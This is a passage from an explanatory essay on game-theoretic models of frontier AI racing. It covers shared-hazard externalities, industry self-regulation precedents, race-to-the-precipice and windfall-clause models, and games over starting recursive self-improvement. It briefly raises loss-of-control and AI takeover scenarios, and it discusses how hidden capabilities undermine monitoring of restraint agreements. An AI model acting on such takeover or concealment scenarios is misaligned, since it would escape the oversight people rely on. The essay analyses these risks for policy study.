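The overuse result holds even though no developer uses up a share of a catastrophe the way a fisherman uses up fish. This difference is one objection to the commons reading, but the derivation of the hazard externality does not involve dividing a stock between users.

The objection affects the choice of remedy. According to Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people usually concluded from Hardin that only private ownership or outside coercion could prevent ruin. Private ownership works for a pasture because each herdsman can fence off a part and then bears all the damage from his own cattle. Developers cannot divide up everyone's survival in this way, which leaves coercion or some arrangement among the developers themselves.

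### Public tolerance as a divided resource

The willingness of the public and regulators to let developers continue their work may be a better match for the fishery. Suppose a government would tolerate one serious AI accident but halt frontier development after a second. The developer that has the first accident uses up that tolerance for every developer.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, describe how this works in other industries. Outsiders often cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, so they judge all of them together. When the US government could not work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged every chemical producer for the clean-up. Barnett and King cite a study in which a recall by one drug company reduced its rivals' share prices by about 1%, and another in which electrical utilities as a group lost market value after the 1979 Three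 Mile Island nuclear accident. When they wrote in 2008, American regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since that accident.

Barnett and King studied the US chemical industry, whose reputation collapsed in the 1980s, above all after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's trade association created a safety code called Responsible Care. They found that accidents at one firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis, and less once the code existed. According to *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, related companies' share prices fell in the days after each accident, whoever was at fault.

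Trout expects something similar in AI, where an "AI Three Mile Island" could destroy public trust and bring on a new "AI winter", a long slump in the industry. Trout suggests that making developers collectively liable for any uncovered catastrophic losses would help them see that they share this problem.

Scholars disagree about what kind of good this tolerance is. Barnett and King call it a commons but note that firms can only damage it, not physically deplete it as they could a fishery. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies* argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, which depends on the worst performer. That model fits if the public judges all developers by the most careless one, but it fits less well if every accident reduces tolerance, because the number of accidents then matters as well as the worst record.

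Tolerance resembles a divided resource because developers lose different amounts when it runs out. A ban on frontier training would hurt the developer with the most ambitious plans most, and would barely affect a company with no such plans. Crowding on a fishing ground is similarly uneven in its effects, whereas a catastrophe would harm even developers that had gone slowly.

Protecting tolerance is also different from protecting people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, warn that a shared code can hide poor performers by making them look like everyone else. Barnett and King observe that several studies of self-regulation found benefits for the firms but no evidence that members reduced their harmful practices. Developers that cared only about their common reputation could protect it either by having fewer accidents or by hiding them better.

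### Hardin's pessimism and Ostrom's conditions

Ostrom's objection to Hardin, as Garrido-Merchán explains it, was that he had described open access, where anyone may take anything. The commons that lasted had members and rules, and they tended to share eight features:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users;
- rules that suit local conditions and match what members take to what they contribute;
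- a say for most members in changing the rules;
- monitors who are users or answer to them;
- penalties that start small and grow with the offence;
- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes;
- a government that lets members organise;
- for large systems, several levels of organisation.

Garrido-Merchán applies this list to shared data, computing power and models. Ostrom drew it from cases where people divide a resource, but it is still useful for checking whether developers could govern a shared hazard.

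Membership is the easiest condition for developers to meet, at least within one country. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and they know who the others are. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. But a foreign developer outside the accord can endanger the members as much as any signatory can, and they can't cut it off the way an irrigation district can cut off water to a farmer who refuses to join.

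The accord's monitoring is weaker than it looks. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. But it does not require the audit results to be made public, and it sets no speed limit for an auditor to check. In Ostrom's cases, users could find out whether their neighbours were cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive and restraint harder to sustain.

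The accord sets no penalties, so it has no graduated sanctions. Responsible Care had much the same weakness. Members assessed their own progress, no third party had to verify it, and when King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Later research was more favourable. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that, after changes to the programme, participants were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

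After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that people generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) attributes the nuclear industry's success to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action, and recommends emphasizing the same features in frontier AI.

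The best precedent for developers is self-government backed by a regulator. Developers would have difficulty penalising one another themselves, because antitrust law restricts how competitors may punish each other. Antitrust law also makes it harder to meet Ostrom's condition that government let members organise, since an agreement to slow down is the kind that American law protects least.

Only some of the remaining conditions are met. The signatories plan regular meetings to set standards, which gives them a say in the rules, but the four layers include no procedure for disputes between companies. They also give the public no representation, and even a well-run club of developers would have reason to ignore the public's losses.

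Timing may be the hardest difference to overcome. Barnett and King note that people often create such institutions only after a crisis. Maine lobster fishermen began to regulate themselves after the fishery's collapse closed important canneries, but the lobsters could still recover. Developers might similarly learn from a small accident, but not from one that ends the industry.

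## The view that the contest for the lead is the main cause

In the provision and commons games, developers underspend on safety or go too fast even if none of them cares about beating the others. On a third view, most of the danger comes from the wish to beat the others, because a developer can care more about losing the market to a rival than about its share of a common risk.

Suppose three developers compete for a market worth 90. They are level, so each has a one-in-three chance of winning it and an expected gain of 30. If one finishes a month early, its chance rises to 40%. Its expected gain rises by 6, and each rival's falls by 3. If all three finish a month early, their chances stay the same and nobody gains.

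A contest differs from both standard games. In a provision game, a contribution leaves the other players better off. In a commons game, the player that takes more gets something new, such as fish or the revenue from an extra product, and the harm to others is a side effect. In a pure contest, a player's whole gain comes from reducing its rivals' chances of winning. Each developer benefits from moving faster, even though the total prize is fixed and the group gains nothing.

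A contest alone wastes effort but endangers no one. It becomes dangerous when a developer can get ahead by skipping precautions and a disaster would harm everyone, so models of an AI race usually combine a contest with a shared hazard.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out a simple model that later researchers have built on. Each developer has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

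A developer's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a rival's success is as good for the developer as its own, and at e = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That would bring the runner-up about s − Δ, while letting the leader win brings it (1 − e)s. It prefers to let the leader win if

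s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the chance of a disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 40%. With no enmity the leader takes every precaution, because the only drawback of safety in this model is a worse place in the race.

The model's least intuitive result is that knowing more about capability can make disaster more likely. Suppose there are two developers with full enmity and μ = 2, so that capability can differ by twice as much as anyone could gain by dropping all precautions. If neither developer knows any capability, including its own, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 33% chance of disaster, and if each knows both, 42%. A developer that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader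 that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut precautions. Developers that know neither capability can't tell when taking risks would help. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low.

Secrecy helps only if nobody is trying to keep an agreement, so this model does not show that developers should hide their progress. In the model, developers choose once and never react to one another. When firms can react, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

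Racing can also benefit the racers. Han and colleagues studied racing with evolutionary models, in which developers learn from one another's results. Bova, Müller and Harack write in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that firms in these models often ignore safety norms, hoping to beat their rivals, unless policy gives them a reason not to. Han and colleagues argued in 2020 that ignoring safety norms conflicts with the collective interest only under some conditions of risk and timing.

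An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Two careful developers share a market worth 100. Recklessness brings the products out sooner, which raises the market's value to 120. A lone reckless developer takes all of it, and two reckless ones split it. But if either is reckless, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

Against a careful rival, a developer gets 120(1 − p) by being reckless and 50 by being careful, so recklessness is the better choice if p is below 58%. Against a reckless rival, recklessness is always better, because a careful developer would get nothing. If both are reckless, each gets 60(1 − p), which is more than 50 if p is below 17%, so in that range the race makes both developers better off. Between 17% and 58%, they race even though both would gain from an agreement to be careful. Above 58%, each prefers to be careful as long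 as the other is, though they could still both end up reckless. Counting the public's losses would lower the 17% threshold, perhaps by a lot.

### The most reckless developer

Armstrong and colleagues give all developers the same enmity. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets developers differ in how much they want to win. Each developer decides how much freedom to allow its AI. More freedom makes the AI stronger in the contest, but beyond some unknown level it causes a catastrophe for everyone. That level is the same for every AI, so the risk depends only on the least restrained one.

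A developer that is more careful than the least careful one can loosen its restraints to match, which improves its odds of winning without adding risk. In equilibrium, therefore, all developers choose the same level of restraint. Nobody gains by tightening alone, so a level holds as long as nobody gains by loosening further. The developer most tempted to loosen is the one that values winning most relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe. If that developer doesn't gain by loosening further, neither do the others, so persuading the others to care more about safety does not change which levels hold.

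The result holds even if every developer wants to avoid a catastrophe. Suppose there are two developers, each of whom values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and that the risk rises in proportion to the AI's freedom. If an AI that is 10% stronger has odds of about 1.3 to 1 of winning, the chance of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 7%. If the same advantage gives odds of 17 to 1, the chance is 42%. It is also always an equilibrium for both developers to drop all restraint, because neither can reduce the risk alone once the other has done so.

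Polborn's conclusion about the most reckless developer depends on the shared threshold. If developers' accidents are at least partly independent, a careful developer does reduce the risk, and its views matter too.

### Separating the contest from the hazard externality

In their model, Armstrong and colleagues assume that rivalry causes all of the danger, so the model cannot show how the contest compares with the hazard externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the two. It follows three developers through a "takeoff period", which starts when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to put into capability research, while safety research always gets 5%. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses. If there is no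 catastrophe, each developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π.

The derivation works out whether a developer would accept one more month of delay. V, the value of a month, is the amount by which the total hazard falls when all developers take a month longer. If V is 8.3% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, one more month would lower that chance to about 73%. In the paper's main case, V is higher when developers go faster, so each developer slows down until V has fallen to what that developer loses from a month of delay.

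Each of N developers creates 1/N of the hazard, so a developer that delays alone reduces the hazard by only V/N. The developer weighs that reduction against two costs. The first is that profits arriving a month later are worth less to it, discounted at a monthly rate r.

The second cost is its worse odds of winning the prize. How much worse depends on the contest sensitivity, κ. A month's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. When all are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and a month of delay lowers that probability by

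κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N).

Multiplying by Π gives the expected loss. The developer compares this with everything it stands to have if there is no catastrophe, which is B + Π/N. Dividing one by the other gives a proportional loss of

κ(N − 1)π/N,

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB). The developer stops slowing down when the benefit of a month equals the two costs:

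V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives the paper's main condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The paper uses r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075, π = 0.5 and N = 3. The first term, Nr, is 0.75%. This consists of 0.25% for ordinary discounting, which even a perfectly coordinated industry would count, and 0.50% for the hazard externality. The contest term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The two terms add up to 8.25%, which the paper rounds to 8.3%.

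Under a common rule, all three developers delay together. Nobody's odds change, and the industry takes the whole hazard into account, so the condition is V = r, or 0.25%. A racing developer requires 33 times as much safety from a month of delay.

| | Safety required from a month of delay | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
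| Racing | 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

*The 37 months comes from applying the paper's formula for arrival dates to its 3.1% research share.*

### Why the order of removal matters

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or about 91% of that reduction. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and then removing the contest accounts for only about 39% of the 69-point reduction. The average of the two orders is about 65%.

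The first column of the table shows why. Discounting gives a developer a reason to hurry worth 0.25% a month, and the contest gives one worth 2.5%. The externality triples both, because each developer ignores two thirds of the hazard. It therefore adds 5 of the contest's 7.5 points, but those 5 points could be attributed to either the contest or the externality, since they depend on both. Because the two multiply, it makes little sense to ask which one really produces the speed.

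The average is a reasonable convention, but a policymaker may care more about what each remedy would do alone. In the main case, ending the contest would leave a 12% chance of catastrophe, while making developers account for all the hazard they create would leave a 33% chance. If the inputs are right, this supports the view that the contest is the main cause.

### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has measured the contest sensitivity κ. The paper assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then finds the κ that would make this their best choice. At that speed V is 8.3%. Discounting and the externality explain 0.75%, and the paper attributes the rest to the contest. Anything else that makes developers hurry, such as overconfidence about safety, would therefore be counted as an effect of the contest.

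The fitted value is not absurd. It gives a developer with a year's lead over two level rivals a 55% chance of winning the prize, so rivals can still overtake it. But the results depend heavily on this value. If the contest were half as sensitive to a lead, the takeoff period would last 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were twice as sensitive, the figures would be about 15 months and 81%.

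The risk inputs are also assumptions. The 75% comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, which also gives a figure of 40% for a regime of government risk limits. The 40% figure determines how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and therefore how much a month of delay is worth. Refitting the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed makes the hazard externality the larger cause. Removing the contest first then closes 69% of the gap and removing it second closes 20%, for an average of 44%.

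When the risk is below about 12%, discounting and the externality are enough in the model to make developers put half their computing power into capability research, even without a contest. The paper cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5% to 10%. It reasonably argues that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. But a developer acts on its own estimate of the risk. If the people running these companies privately think it is 5%, they may be racing mostly because they see little danger.

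The common rule's 69 months also looks more attractive in the model than it would in practice, because the model leaves out the revenue developers would lose while they wait and what the public would lose by getting better AI years later. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

### Racing to deploy and waiting for others

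In the models so far, a head start is always an advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give firms a reason to let a rival go first, since they can learn from its experience whether the technology is safe. Their model has two firms and two periods. A firm can deploy its AI in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to deploy it. Tests may miss a danger. A firm that deploys an unsafe system pays damages and withdraws it. A firm that goes first with a safe system keeps more than half of the market if the other enters later.

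The paper gives several reasons why going first could be an advantage. Users generate data that improves the product, a better internal model helps build the next one, and customers dislike switching from an assistant that has learned their habits. The paper also cites economists who think the advantage from data is weaker when rivals can get the same data or when additional data soon stops helping.

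The table below applies their formulas to example numbers to show how much depends on this advantage. Suppose a safe product earns 100 per period in total, an unsafe one costs 100 in damages, and the two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe. In the first three rows, the chance that they are unsafe is 55% and tests are perfect. In the last row, the chance is 60% and tests catch an unsafe product 75% of the time.

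| First mover's later market share | Each firm's payoff if both wait | If both deploy | If it deploys alone | If it waits while the other deploys | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 26 | 9 | Both deploy |
| 70% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 | Both wait or both deploy |
| 60% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 18 | Both wait |
| 55%, with imperfect tests | 6.9 | 10 | 2 | 18 | Both wait |

In the first row, each firm deploys regardless of what the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In the second row, neither firm wants to go first, but each would rush if it expected the other to, which they attribute to the fear of missing out. Reassurance might be enough to prevent the second race, but not the first, because there each firm would break a promise to wait.

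The last row is a provision game. Deploying produces knowledge about safety that the other firm can use for free. Both firms would earn more if both deployed, but each prefers to let the other produce the knowledge, so neither deploys. The contest for the lead pushes firms to deploy too early, while free riding pushes them to deploy too late. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the first mover's advantage, the quality of the tests and the chance of danger.

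"Too late" here refers to the firms' profits. Choi and colleagues show that the public is best off when both firms wait, if an unsafe system would do enough harm to society and the second period does not count for much more than the first. In that case, free riding protects people. Similar technology does not guarantee this protection, though. It lets firms learn more from each other's failures, but it also makes it more likely that both products are safe and must share a market, which makes a head start more valuable. With perfect tests, only the second effect remains, so greater similarity makes a race more likely.

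The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. If the system caused a catastrophe that ended the industry, nobody would be left to withdraw it or learn from the experiment.

### Making it less important to win

A single developer can do little about the contest by dropping out. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one of the three developers slows to the common rule's pace, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. They cut back because each now has a better chance of the prize, and so a little more to lose in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring if it bound all three.

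The same paper's more surprising remedy is for every developer to publish all its capability findings immediately. All developers would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too. A developer with private findings gets all the time its research saves but bears only a third of the hazard. When everyone shares findings, its research moves the common frontier by only a third as much, so it counts a third of the time saved and a third of the hazard. It then weighs a month of delay just as the industry would, with V = r.

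This turns capability research into a public good, which developers have little reason to rush. In the model, research costs no money and matters only through its effect on timing and danger. If it did cost money, each developer would be tempted to leave it to the others, and progress might be even slower.

The result holds only if developers publish all their findings immediately, and releasing an occasional open model falls far short of that. A developer that publishes after six months has a six-month lead, which brings back part of the contest. It could also keep its best findings private, which would be hard to prove. Published findings would reach foreign rivals and people who want to do harm with AI. The model leaves out both groups, and the only danger it includes is that developers lose control of their own systems.

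Another remedy is to share the prize through a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020 for the sake of fairness, and Bova and colleagues later added it to the model of Armstrong and colleagues to test its effect on safety.

Suppose the winner gives away a share τ of its profits, and developers regard money given to the chosen causes as a fraction d as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by

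(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If τ is 0.5 and d is 0.2, enmity falls to 56% of its original level. In the earlier example of a leader with an advantage of 0.3 and full enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 46%.

The choice of causes therefore matters. If developers saw no value in the causes, d would be 1 and the clause would have no effect on safety, however much they pledged, because it would make winning and avoiding a disaster less attractive by the same proportion. The clause improves safety by making losing more bearable, so the money has to go to something that the losers also want.

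Bova and colleagues find that joining is often in every firm's interest, and more often when the race is more dangerous. They suggest that the clause should take effect only if all competitors sign, so that nobody gives up profits while a rival keeps its own. In their model, firms rarely want to leave after learning who is ahead. The hardest problem is making the winner pay, because a company with AI powerful enough to earn such profits might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

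Sharing would also have to cover whatever developers are competing for. Profits are easy to divide, but political influence and the prestige of being first are not. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cutting the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter still leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe, down from 75%, and a windfall clause does not address the hazard externality.

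## The view that self-interest can be enough for caution

On all the views covered so far, self-interested developers will be less careful than they should be. Some writers think self-interest can be enough to make a developer careful, and they give two separate arguments. The first is that if a project is likely enough to ruin the developer that starts it, the developer should leave it alone, whatever its rivals do. The second is that customers may refuse to buy an unsafe product, or may pay more for a safe one.

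### How large the risk has to be

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) expresses the argument about danger as a two-player game. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which builds a better one, and so on. Two developers each decide whether to start such a process. A developer that starts gains 1, and each start causes expected damage r to each developer. The damage is measured relative to a developer's own gain, so r can be larger than 1. For example, a 10% chance of losing 15 times the gain makes r equal to 3/2.

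| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Developer holds back | −r | 0 |

*Payoffs to the developer. The rival faces the same table.*

Starting changes a developer's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the rival does, so it starts if r is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is worse than nothing if r is above 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma: each developer does better by starting, but both would prefer that neither did. Conitzer works through three values of r:

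| r | Both start | One starts alone | The one that holds back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Both start, and both lose |
| 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Neither starts |

When a developer starts, it ignores the damage r that it does to its rival, which is the hazard externality again. The externality is largest at r = 3/2, but it no longer matters there because the developer's own share of the damage is enough to keep it from starting. Self-interest works better here than in the earlier examples partly because the choice is all or nothing. In those examples, developers could choose any speed, and each always went at least a little too fast.

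### When a second project adds no danger

So far the risks add up. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Two projects are then no more dangerous than one, so each developer gets 1 − r if both start. At r = 3/2, the payoffs are:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer starts | −1/2 | −1/2 |
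| Developer holds back | −3/2 | 0 |

Each player's best choice is now to do whatever the rival does. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each player prefers restraint if the others show it. Conitzer compares it to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't, but if the other's candles are burning, one more makes no difference.

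How much assurance does a developer need? Suppose it thinks its rival will start with probability q. Starting gives it 1 − r in either case, while holding back gives it −rq on average. It holds back if

q < 1 − 1/r.

For restraint to be its best choice, a developer must be at least two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back when r = 3/2, but only 10% confident when r = 10. Greater danger lowers the confidence required, but it never makes restraint the best reply to a rival that is certain to start.

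Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. The same calculation covers the cases in between:

| Danger added by a second project | Starting benefits both | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Holding back is always best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | r below 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | Never | Above 1 |
| Half as much | r below 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Above 2 |
| None | r below 1 | Never | Above 1 | Never |

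The top row applies better if developers' accidents would have separate causes, such as one company's careless testing, and the bottom row applies better if every developer uses similar methods with the same hidden flaw.

Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium, since doing nothing ought to be the default. His best explanation is that developers have pushed ahead with less dangerous systems for years, so each expects the others to keep going when the danger rises.

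### Why RAND finds a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries rather than two companies. Each chooses between careful and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. One country is certain to develop AGI first. It receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c.

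Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If the gain from accelerating alone is greater than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the gain is 20 before subtracting the cost.

| Shared cost c | Both careful | Both accelerate | One accelerates alone | Its careful rival | Game |
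|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 10 | Assurance game |

Despite the RAND report's title, then, a high enough risk also removes the dilemma in its model. But even if c is enormous, a country won't hold back when its rival accelerates. The cost arises only once, however many countries accelerate, so joining the rival adds no danger.

That is also true of Conitzer's game when the risks do not add up, yet his game then has no prisoner's dilemma. The games differ because the RAND model includes a contest, in which accelerating alone moves 20 from the rival to the country that accelerates. If both accelerate, they gain nothing and still bear the cost. In Conitzer's game, a developer that starts creates something new and takes nothing from its rival. Conitzer notes that a rival's start could also be counted as a gain or a loss. If it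 counts as a loss of 1 and the risks do not add up, his game becomes the RAND game, with r equal to c divided by 20 in this example. Every r below 1 then gives a prisoner's dilemma.

In both games, the players choose once, at the same time, so a country or developer cannot provoke or reassure its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. They reject the claim that racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does, for this reason and because they think racing increases several risks and may bring smaller benefits than its supporters believe.

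### Restraint between rivals that can react

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can react to each other's speed. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety methods can handle, rises at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A firm can race, going at top speed, or pace, keeping level with the threshold.

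Suppose a racing firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, a racing rival takes 10 percentage points off that growth, and the threshold rises at half of top speed. While the leading firm is above the threshold, disaster occurs at a constant rate of λ a year. If both firms race, profits grow by 10% a year. If both pace, profits grow by 5% a year with no danger. A yearly risk of losing everything reduces the value of future profits just as slower growth would, so both firms prefer pacing if λ is above 5%.

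A leading firm that paces while its rival keeps racing gives up more. Its own progress adds 10% a year to its profits instead of 20%, and the rival's progress still subtracts 10 points, so its profits stop growing. Pacing alone is worthwhile only if λ is above 10%.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Racing forever is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Yes | No |
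| 5% to 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10% | No | Yes |

The boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the threshold speed as a share of top speed, α is the growth a firm gains from its own racing, and β is the growth it loses when a rival races. When the danger grows with the distance above the threshold, a weighted average of the risk replaces λ.

The middle row resembles an assurance game played over time. If the risk is 8% and firms discount future profits at 15% a year, permanent pacing is worth 10 years of current profits to each firm, and permanent racing only 7.7. They can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when racing is a credible threat, firms that start level with the threshold can pace permanently if and only if both prefer it to permanent racing. Competition for profits does not prevent permanent pacing, because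 if one firm speeds up, its rival soon races too.

The result is less reassuring about low risks. At a risk of 3% a year, both firms make more money by racing, and ten years above the threshold would carry a 26% chance of disaster. The public might reasonably object, even though the firms have not failed to cooperate.

Starting late also makes restraint harder, because firms above the threshold still run the risk while they wait for safety to catch up. At a risk of 8%, two evenly matched firms in this example would pause if catching up took less than about 2.3 years. If it took longer, they would do better to keep racing, even though both would have preferred never to get so far ahead of safety.

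Faster safety progress helps by lowering the boundaries in the table. They would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4% if the threshold rose at 80% of top speed. But Fudenberg and Koh take the threshold's speed as given, so nobody in the model has to pay for the research that raises it. A firm that would gladly pace may still leave that research to its rival, as in the provision game.

### How long a firm can hide

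The threat to race deters a firm from speeding up only if its rivals would find out, so hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh model this secrecy as a lag between developing a system and deploying it. A firm that races during the lag keeps its extra lead even after its rival starts racing too.

In the example above, the longest lag at which pacing survives depends heavily on the risk:

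| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 1.0 year |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |

*Calculated from the paper's formulas with the growth and discount rates above.*

Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. If the risk is above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium no matter how long the lag is. If it is below 5%, even perfect openness would not help. Between 5% and 10%, firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest "embedded evaluators", outside experts who follow a company's unreleased work, as one way to do this.

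### Developers that disagree about the risk

In all these games, the players agree on how dangerous the technology is. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, and it may be the most serious one for the argument about danger.

Suppose that one developer puts r at 3/4 and the other at 3/2. If the risks add up, the optimist starts and the pessimist holds back, which prevents the damage that the pessimist's own project would have done but not the damage from the optimist's. If the risks do not add up, both start. The optimist starts whatever its rival does, and the pessimist, knowing this, starts too because it expects to lose 1/2 by starting and 3/2 by holding back. Even a developer that put r at 10 would start, since it would expect to lose 9 by starting and 10 by holding back. High average concern about the risk is therefore not enough for caution, because the most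 optimistic developer can lead all the others to start. In Polborn's model, the developer that most wants to win has similar power.

Agreement may be hard to reach. Conitzer describes an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where most participants would have put r well above 3/2. His working group tried to list the conditions that would make it sensible to start recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to preventing an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. If people concerned about safety cannot agree on what they are trying to prevent, competing companies are unlikely to agree on its probability.

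The people who make the decision are also a selected group, because when employees who see a high risk leave, those who see a lower one have more say. Conitzer mentions Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic because he thought both companies were "gambling with our lives".

Even with agreement, a company's financial self-interest may allow great danger. A company worth 100 might consider a project that would raise its value to 150 or, with probability p, destroy the company. With no rivals, the project gives it an expected value of 150(1 − p), which is more than 100 if p is below one third. Its managers may be much more careful if they expect the disaster to kill them too. For catastrophic risks, the case that self-interest can be enough for caution depends more on managers' fear for their own lives than on their duty to shareholders.

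### Customers who pay for safety

The argument about customers requires only that careful development bring in more money, even if there is no risk of a disaster that would ruin the developer. In a version of the RAND game that continues until AGI arrives, the countries earn ordinary returns in each round before then. In the example with a cost of 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 10 once AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, ordinary returns continue for nine rounds on average, and careful development is stable if it earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, ordinary returns continue for only one round on average, and careful development has to earn at least 10 more per round.

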